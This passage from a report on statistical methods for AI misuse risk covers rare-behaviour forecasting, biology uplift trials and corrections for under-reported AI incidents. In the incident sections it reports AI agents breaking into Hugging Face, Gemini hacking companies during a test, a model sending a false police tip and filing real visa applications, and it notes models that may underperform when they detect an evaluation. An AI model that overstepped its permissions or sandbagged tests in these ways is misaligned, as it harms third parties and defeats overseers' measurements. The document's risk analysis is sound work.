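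In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from tested queries to untested ones. For each test query, they measure p, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 test queries, for example, they can forecast p for the most dangerous query among 100,000.

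For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the main misuse tests, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is far larger than the 0.8 in the worked example, even though the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a lognormal distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes models so that such forecasts of their failures become more accurate.

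Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates still predicted the average and worst-case risk for unseen queries, so testing a varied set of queries is a better guide than estimating the risk of one query precisely. An attacker who keeps adapting queries until one works is harder to represent in a test set.

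*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI reduces the mismatch between tests and real use. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays past real conversations with it and counts unwanted responses. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its predictions in advance. According to a summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, against 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. The models also showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

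The method works least well when an AI system uses tools, because its behaviour then depends on files, networks and outside services that testers have to imitate. Models of cyberattacks depend heavily on this kind of tool use. Past conversations also contain few examples of misuse that only a more capable system would make possible, so an analyst would still need to allow for a large transfer error in those cases.

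## What small or null uplift studies say about misuse risk

Uplift studies test people who use an AI system, which removes part of the transfer error, but they take months and usually involve few participants. In the largest study in a biology laboratory, researchers found no significant effect. Some readers took this as evidence that the risk is low, while others thought the AI models of the time were not good enough yet. Risk modelers need to decide how far such a result should move their estimate.

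### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how AI affects laboratory skills, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, with equipment and goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

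The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. Two more successes in the AI group would have made the ratio 1.18.

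Most of the other outcomes slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. It gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), which is the estimate needed for a node covering the core sequence. For a typical new task of the same kind it gave 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), which is the estimate needed for a node covering a single laboratory step. Both estimates are post hoc, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They are still more informative than the nine successes alone, provided that AI affects success on the tasks in similar ways.

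### Power and "not significant"

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Active Site had planned for 90% power, on the assumption that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The tasks proved much harder than its advisers and pilot tests had suggested. With only 6.6% of the internet group succeeding, the researchers calculated afterwards that they had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power for an odds ratio of 3. (An odds ratio compares the odds of success in the two groups.)

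A study with 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 has a 64% chance of a non-significant result if the effect is that large, and about a 95% chance if the AI system has no effect. A non-significant result alone therefore favours no effect over an odds ratio of 2 by 95 to 64, or about 1.5 to 1. The actual counts are more informative, because four against five is further from a large effect than a result that narrowly missed significance would be.

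| True odds ratio | Success rate with AI | Power | Evidence for no effect, from the verdict alone | From the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 3.5 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |

The last column uses the normal approximation from the worked update below. An analyst who thought that no effect and an odds ratio of 2 were equally likely would now give the odds ratio of 2 a probability of 28%, which is lower than before but still substantial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

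### Updating a forecast with the trial

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. These imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which can serve as the median of a prior. The survey did not produce a distribution for the ratio, so the analyst has to choose the prior's width. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that the true ratio is within a factor of three of the median, between 0.75 and 6.75.

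Ratios are easier to update on a log scale, where their distributions are roughly normal and the weighted average from the previous section applies. Each source gets a weight of one over its variance:

prior: mean = ln 2.25 = 0.81, standard deviation = ln 3/1.96 = 0.56, weight = 3.2
trial: mean = ln 0.79 = −0.24, standard deviation = ln(2.62/0.24)/3.92 = 0.61, weight = 2.7
posterior: mean = (3.2 × 0.81 − 2.7 × 0.24)/5.9 = 0.33, standard deviation = 1/√5.9 = 0.41

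Converted back from logs, the posterior median ratio is 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.6 to 3.1. The probability that AI at least doubles the success rate falls from 58% to 19%. A risk model that multiplies its nodes needs the mean ratio, which falls from 2.6 to 1.5, reducing the expected loss by about 42%. The node for success with AI falls by more than 42%, because novices also did worse without AI than the forecasters had expected.

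A sceptic might start from a median of 1, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 2. The table shows the result for both priors, first using the main outcome and then using the hierarchical estimate for the core tasks instead. An analyst cannot update on both the main outcome and the hierarchical estimate, since they come from the same participants.

| Prior | Before the trial | After the main outcome | After the hierarchical estimate |
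|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based | 2.25 (0.75 to 6.75) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Sceptical | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.8) |

The two priors started more than a factor of two apart, and the posterior medians are about a factor of 1.5 apart. The sceptic learns little from the main outcome because it was close to what a sceptic would have predicted. The assumed width of the forecast-based prior also affects its posterior median. That median would be 1.7 if the analyst had been sure of the 2.25 to within a factor of two, and 1.1 if only to within a factor of five.

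### What the forecasters predicted

The survey's 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

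The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, although none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The virologists' medians for the ratio, however, came closest to the result. They greatly overestimated what a novice can do in a laboratory but expected AI to add relatively little. How useful an expert's estimate is therefore depends on whether the risk model needs a baseline success rate or a multiplier for AI's effect.

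The institute also asked about the eventual harm, a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

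The second round of forecasts was noticeably less spread out, partly because the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results. An analyst who fits a prior to the narrower range would treat some of that social influence as evidence.

### Deciding in advance how far to move

An analyst who updates informally after a surprising result can find reasons to change an estimate a lot or hardly at all. Conditional forecasts prevent this. Before a study starts, experts say what their estimate for a node would be under each of several possible results, and the analyst later uses the one that matches the actual result.

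The institute asked its respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models, the same tasks and the same number of people. In each scenario, 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The forecast therefore rose roughly linearly, by about 0.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the AI group's success rate. If a repeat found 15%, the analyst would set the node to about 0.5% without another round of elicitation.

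The forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk rose only 2.3-fold when novices' laboratory success rose fivefold. One would expect this if they thought about a third of the risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest came from elsewhere, such as accidents and trained scientists. Multiplying the whole risk by five would assume that every outbreak starts with a novice.

A coherent set of conditional forecasts has to average out to the forecaster's present estimate:

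P(outbreak) = Σ P(result) × P(outbreak | result)

The published medians fit this poorly. The median respondent initially expected 27% success with AI in 2025. The line gives an outbreak risk of about 0.7% for that result, but the unconditional median was 0.3%. Medians taken over different people can be inconsistent even if every forecaster was consistent, so each forecaster's answers are worth checking before relying on the conditional values.

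The values also apply only to the study the experts imagined. A 25% success rate among 77 people means about 19 successes. Three successes among twelve people would give the same rate but far less evidence, so reading 0.7% off the line would be an overreaction.

### Other uplift studies

Earlier trials that tested planning rather than laboratory work had also found null results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists a 100-participant OpenAI study in which access to GPT-4 improved performance at most slightly over the internet alone. It also lists a RAND Corporation study in which attack plans written with and without a language model did not differ significantly in viability. The RAND study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Neither study should carry much weight in assessing a current system.

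By contrast, the group with AI did better in the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with the internet only. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. The risk ratio is 3, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. If an analyst assumes that the pilot and Active Site's trial measured the same ratio, adding the pilot raises the posterior median for that ratio from 1.4 to 1.6.

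The Los Alamos researchers did not intend the pilot as a hypothesis test, and its observations are probably more useful than its counts. In an early version, the AI model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Such observations can help an analyst judge which failures a better model would fix.

AI had a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, with or without access to several AI models. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is closer to 3.4. The two measures are similar only when success rates are low. For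 a person who already succeeds half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 means 81% success, a risk ratio of only 1.6.

The sample was also smaller than the narrow interval suggests. Ten people answered all the multiple-choice and written questions, and another 47 mostly did one coding problem each. On one of the eight sets of tasks, AI gave no advantage (53% with AI, 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to add. In several other sets, AI models working alone outscored the novices who used them.

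With the transfer error of 0.8 from the previous section, the computer-based study's odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the posterior median for a node about laboratory work from 1.4 to 1.7. Without any transfer error, the median would rise to 3.1, because the study would outweigh both the prior and the laboratory trial. A model with separate nodes for planning and laboratory work avoids much of this problem, because each study then informs the node it resembles.

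Two trials from the second half of 2026 also tested only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some participants planned with AI from the start, and others first planned without it and then used it to improve their plans. This let the study measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. But they count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so there may still be a real effect in the other three domains.

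In November, the developer of an AI model called Beam reported a trial with 20 novices, ten using Beam and ten using another model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The design cannot support that conclusion because everyone had an AI model. The trial measures only the difference between Beam and Kimi K3, which is just as likely to be small if both models help a great deal as if neither does. With ten people per group and a pass or fail outcome, the trial would also have only about a 29% chance of finding a significant difference if the true success rates were 10% and 40%. It therefore provides almost no evidence for a node about uplift over the internet, and the analyst should leave that estimate unchanged.

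### How evidence ages

Writing for METR, a senior author of Active Site's trial said that four new frontier models came out while it was running. By November 2026, the models that participants had used for most of the trial were more than a year old. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A pre-release model has since outperformed all the experts on one of SecureBio's tests.

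Better test scores do not necessarily mean more help in the laboratory, but the AI group's transcripts and notebooks provide direct evidence on why the 2025 models helped so little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed them with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

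The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Much of the failure came from wrong advice about a problem that can be solved on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, it suggests that the null result will not hold for long.

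One way to give less weight to an old study is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. The analyst raises the old study's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(θ | old data) ∝ p(old data | θ)ᵃ × p(θ)

The old study counts in full at a = 1 and not at all at a = 0. For success counts, a scales both the successes and the sample size, so at a = 0.5, four successes among 77 people count as two among 38.5. On the log scale, a multiplies the trial's weight of 2.7. The table applies this discount to the forecast-based prior.

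| Power a | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 to 6.75 |

The choice of a looks arbitrary, but the analyst can connect it to a judgment about how much has changed. If σ is the standard error of the old result and ω is the standard deviation of the change in the log ratio since then, the matching power is

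a = σ²/(σ² + ω²)

For Active Site's trial, σ is 0.61. Setting the power a to 0.5 makes ω 0.61 as well, so the true ratio may have moved by up to a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. An analyst who thinks it could plausibly have moved by a factor of two at most would set a to about 0.75.

The two groups can have different powers. What a novice can do with the internet alone changes slowly, so the internet-only group's five successes among 76 people may remain a good baseline for years. The analyst could keep that result at full weight and discount only the AI group's.

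A power prior has a drawback that matters for AI, which is that it makes the old result weaker without saying which way the truth has moved. As a falls, the estimate returns to the prior, and the prior here was itself a forecast about mid-2025 models. With a sceptical prior centred on 1, discounting the trial would leave the estimate near 1 however much AI improved. If the analyst expects improvement, the model should include it:

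log ratio now = log ratio at the time of the trial + expected change + random change

Suppose the expected change is 0.3 a year on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4. One year after the trial, the posterior of 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) becomes 1.9 (0.6 to 5.8). The 0.3 is invented, and there is little evidence for any particular value. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters in the institute's survey expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, a rise of only about 0.1 a year. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

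Repeating the trial would replace this guesswork with data. The METR article proposes a new trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. Most of that cost is fixed, so testing several AI models in one trial would add little expense. Two or three repeats with the same tasks would give a first estimate of the yearly change, and their results could be pooled around a trend.

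### Novices, experts and real attackers

Even a current trial would measure only its own participants, whose circumstances differ from an attacker's in ways that push the estimate both up and down. Active Site made the tasks easier by providing equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and by running its AI models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. But participants had only 156 hours, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and received four hours of training in using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. A determined attacker might spend a year on the project and learn to use the AI much better.

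The missing safety filters may matter less than they seem to, because almost 90% of the participants with AI in the computer-based study reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. But safeguards have also changed since 2025. A risk model should therefore have a separate node for them, so that the analyst can update it without changing the uplift estimate.

Some critics of the trial worry more about trained biologists, arguing that AI would make experts dangerous before it made novices dangerous. The arithmetic partly supports them. If AI doubles the odds of success, a novice who starts at 6.6% gains about 6 percentage points, while an expert who starts at 60% gains 15. Novices could still account for more of the total risk if enough of them try. A model should therefore give each class of attacker its own nodes for baseline success, uplift and number of attempts.

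Hardly any data exist for the expert nodes. Anterola and colleagues write that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, and that nobody else can replicate them because the methods are not standardised. In one Anthropic trial from 2025, AI raised the scores of written protocols by a factor of 1.97, but a protocol's score is not the probability that it would succeed in the laboratory. An AI model that detects an uplift trial may also perform below its ability.

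An analyst can apply the novice result to experts only by adding a lot of uncertainty for the difference between the two groups. Adding a transfer error of 0.8 to the posterior from Active Site's trial leaves the median at 1.4 but widens the 95% interval to between 0.2 and 8. That range would rule out almost none of the views people held about experts before the trial.

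## Correcting incident counts for missed and unreported cases

An incident count includes only cases that someone noticed, connected with AI and made public, and nobody knows how many others there were. This makes it hard to update a risk model directly from the count, even though incidents, unlike uplift trials with volunteers, involve real attackers, users and harm.

### The thinned count

If cases occur at random and each has the same chance of entering the record, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with a lower mean:

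reports ~ Poisson(λ × E × d × a × r)

Here λ is the true rate per unit of exposure E, d is the chance that someone detects a case, a is the chance that they then attribute it to AI, and r is the chance that they then disclose it. If these chances are 80%, 50% and 40%, the overall reporting probability is 16%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds three more filters for public databases. Someone has to record the case, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Six filters that each pass 70% of cases would together pass 12%.

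The count depends only on the product of these factors. Four reports imply about 8 cases if the reporting probability is 50%, and about 80 if it is 5%. Under either combination, the expected number of reports is four and the probability of exactly four is 20%. The analyst therefore cannot tell them apart from the data and needs a prior for the reporting probability.

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the share of cases that get reported lies between 5% and 50%, with a median of 16%. Four reports then suggest about 25 cases, with a 90% interval from about 6 to 100. With 400 reports, the estimate is 2,500 and the interval runs from about 800 to 8,000. Having a hundred times as many reports narrows the interval only from a 17-fold range to a 10-fold one. Uncertainty about the reporting rate limits how far extra reports can narrow the interval, much as transfer error limits the value of extra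 test items.

If experts have also given a prior for the rate, the count updates both the rate and the reporting probability. Suppose they put the rate at a median of 100 cases a year with an error factor of 10. At 16% reporting, the analyst expects 16 reports in a year but sees only four. On a log scale, each estimate shifts to close part of this gap, in proportion to its prior variance. The median estimate of the rate falls to 37 a year, and the estimated reporting probability falls to 12%. An analyst who treated the four reports as a complete count would lower the estimated rate to about 6 a year.

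An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. If only 5% of attacks were reported, the upper bound on the attack rate after three years without a report would be 20 a year, compared with one a year if every attack were reported.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch carry marks. Analysts can use this method, capture-recapture, on two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all cases, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

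total = (40 × 30)/12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different cases, so about 42 are missing from both. The total is uncertain because the lists overlap so little, and a rough 95% interval runs from 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Two lists compiled from the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose the press covers 50 of 200 cases, and one database records 40 of those 50 while the other records 30. The databases will share about 24 cases, so the formula gives a total of 50. That is the number of cases the press covered, and the formula would give the same total if the press had covered 50 of 2,000 cases.

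Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst recognises only nine of the 12 shared cases, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three AI incident databases, using a language model to compare records. They instructed the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it would bias a capture-recapture estimate upwards.

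The aviation project *FlightFinder* abandoned the method because the datasets to be compared were not independent. *FlightFinder* combines accident records from many countries, and its developers had planned to compare it with two worldwide compilations, but they had already imported both into their own data. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), the import process would have created the overlap, and no statistical model of the dependence could correct for that.

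With more sources, a model can account for some types of case being easier to find than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a Bayesian version of this approach and estimates that records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. If media reports repeat information from the other sources, true coverage is lower than these estimates.

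Companies could try the method on their own AI agents, whose actions leave traces in several logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for doing so, but uses only synthetic data. Logs from two separate systems may be closer to independent than two databases of news stories, unless the same fault can disable both logs.

### The main AI incident databases

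The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts alleged harms and near harms in which someone implicates an AI system. Volunteers submit articles and human editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions they counted, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. Incident numbers on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 by late September 2026.

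The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope that includes controversies, such as job losses and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). It had 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) later collected 2,034 of its incidents for the period from May 2023 to June 2026.

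The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the largest of the three, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Language models sort news events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM gathers articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to create a separate entry. A lawsuit a year after an accident may therefore count as a second incident. AIM's total was about 17,600 in mid-September 2026 and about 18,900 by 10 November.

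Allmendinger and colleagues show how much these rules matter. After they removed hazards and duplicates from the three databases, 9,001 incidents since 2016 remained, and 6,129 of these came only from AIM. All three databases rely largely on the press, despite their apparent differences. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AIID and AIAAIC draw primarily on news and trade media. A capture-recapture estimate based on the databases' overlap would therefore mainly describe the number of newsworthy cases.

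Confidential reports could help count incidents that public sources miss. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the non-profit MITRE opened a site in 2025 where companies can privately report attacks on AI systems and malicious uses such as voice cloning. But the AI Incident Database's founders had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data widely, and an essay on the database's site acknowledges that after eight years this has not happened as planned.

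### Reporting rates in medicine and other fields

No one has measured what share of AI harms reaches a public database. Analysts can borrow a prior from a field with better data, as nuclear analysts do for new equipment. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the rate was between 82% and 98%, so the true count was about 6 to 50 times the reported count. For specific serious reactions, the median was 85%.

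Reporting may be worse for AI than for drugs, since a doctor knows which drug a patient took, while the victim of a scam may never learn that AI wrote the message. Cybercrime is a closer comparison, but the gap between recorded and estimated losses mentioned earlier does not measure under-reporting alone. The migrant records are much more complete than the drug records, perhaps because several kinds of observer track deaths at sea. An analyst should choose a field for comparison based on who sees the harm and what they gain by reporting it.

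Allmendinger and colleagues made a narrower measurement by comparing 1,901 known incidents with securities filings, in which US-listed companies must tell investors about material risks. Companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), so an analyst who relied on filings would miss nearly all of them. The 1.7% figure does not estimate overall under-reporting, because all 1,901 incidents were already public and many were too small to matter to investors.

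### What companies find and disclose

A developer can report only the incidents it detects. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 60 and detects 10%. If both publish everything they detect, the first reports 16 incidents and the second reports six, so the safer and more careful developer looks worse. A model that compares developers therefore needs a separate reporting probability for each.

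A search for missed incidents can quickly change the count, as happened in 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that raised the known number of security incidents involving AI agents from dozens to tens of thousands, most with no known real-world effect. Before these searches, a short public record would have been poor evidence that agents rarely caused incidents.

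Companies also choose which cases to publish. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI announced its own framework that month and disclosed six more incidents. These six cases help an analyst understand how failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate a rate unless OpenAI also reports how many cases it reviewed and why it left the others out. Publishing details also carries legal risk, because a detailed report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

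Other companies disclose incidents because someone asks. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* requested a comment. The press also tends to pay more attention to famous companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, but the data cannot show how much of this comes from the companies' size and how much from press attention.

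Delays in discovering incidents make recent periods look safer than they were. For example, Anthropic found in late September that one of its AI models had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. If half of the undiscovered cases surface every two months, an analyst will know of only 29% of the cases from a month ago, compared with 88% of those from six months ago. Dividing each month's reported cases by the share expected to have surfaced corrects for this, provided that the delay hasn't changed.

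### Reporting laws in late 2026

New laws will increase reporting, mostly to governments. The table gives the rules for developers of the most capable AI models.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
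| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The EU's AI Office receives the Article 55 reports. Reports on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, go to national authorities under Article 73 of the Act. The Act's code of practice requires developers to collect data on their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the data. None of these EU or state rules requires authorities to publish the reports, so an analyst outside government may never see them.

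The thresholds are also high. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the intrusion, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act required OpenAI to disclose it. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. No US federal law clearly requires reports of such breakouts, although three agencies published voluntary guidance in October.

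For an analyst with access to SB 53 reports, a count of zero therefore means only that developers recognised and reported no critical safety incidents. Lesser incidents have almost no chance of being reported under this law, so the absence of reports is no evidence about their rate.

### When severity or success affects reporting

A single reporting probability is seldom realistic, because severe cases are easier to notice and harder to hide. In the migrant estimates, for example, the midpoints of the two ranges imply that an unrecorded incident killed about two-thirds as many people as a recorded one.

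The analyst can make the reporting probability a function of severity, r(s), and weight each report by 1/r(s):

estimated cases = Σ 1/r(s)

Suppose victims report one severe attack that did $10 million of damage and three minor ones that did $100,000 each. If they report 80% of severe attacks and 5% of minor ones, the estimate is 1.25 severe and 60 minor attacks, or about 61 in total. The correction increases the number of attacks about fifteenfold but raises estimated damage only from $10.3 million to $18.5 million.

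A risk model that multiplies frequency by damage needs both corrections. The average damage in the four reports is $2.6 million, and multiplying it by 61 cases gives $158 million, more than eight times the weighted total. Weighting can't account for a type of case with no reports, because it adds nothing to the sum, however common it may be. For such cases, the analyst has to return to the prior.

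Whether an attack succeeds also affects whether it is reported. Mengesha and colleagues examined Verizon's data on security incidents at financial companies. At large firms, 87% of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches in one year and 96% in the next, compared with 28% and 34% across the whole sector. Large firms have to disclose breaches and probably deal with failed attacks internally, so an analyst who used their records to update a node for attack success would conclude that nearly every attack works. For example, if 5% of attacks succeed and victims report half of the successful ones but only 1% of the failures, 72% of reported attacks will be successes.

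### Exposure and the unit of counting

Even a complete incident count has to be divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to give a rate. US regulators require reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to show what good data make possible. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated distance rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements using two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these estimates would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

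The researchers had less data on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Combining OpenAI's figures with estimates of chatbot use, they calculated that US users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that AI systems responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 (60%) and 4 million in 2025 (33%). The assumed failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations, so the totals for bad responses are probably too high. The researchers found no usable estimate of attempted AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and declined to give a trend.

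The same study found that one database entry can represent one harm or thousands. Its search of the AIID for chatbot responses that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described widespread patterns.

Incidents involving agents are also hard to count because one episode can include many actions. An Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website, which could count as one incident or 20. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face intrusion. Twenty independent events would give a rate with a standard error of about 22%, but 20 actions with a common cause are closer to one event, which would give a standard error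 of about 100%. A statistical model can treat episodes as Poisson events and give the number of actions per episode its own distribution.

### When reports rise

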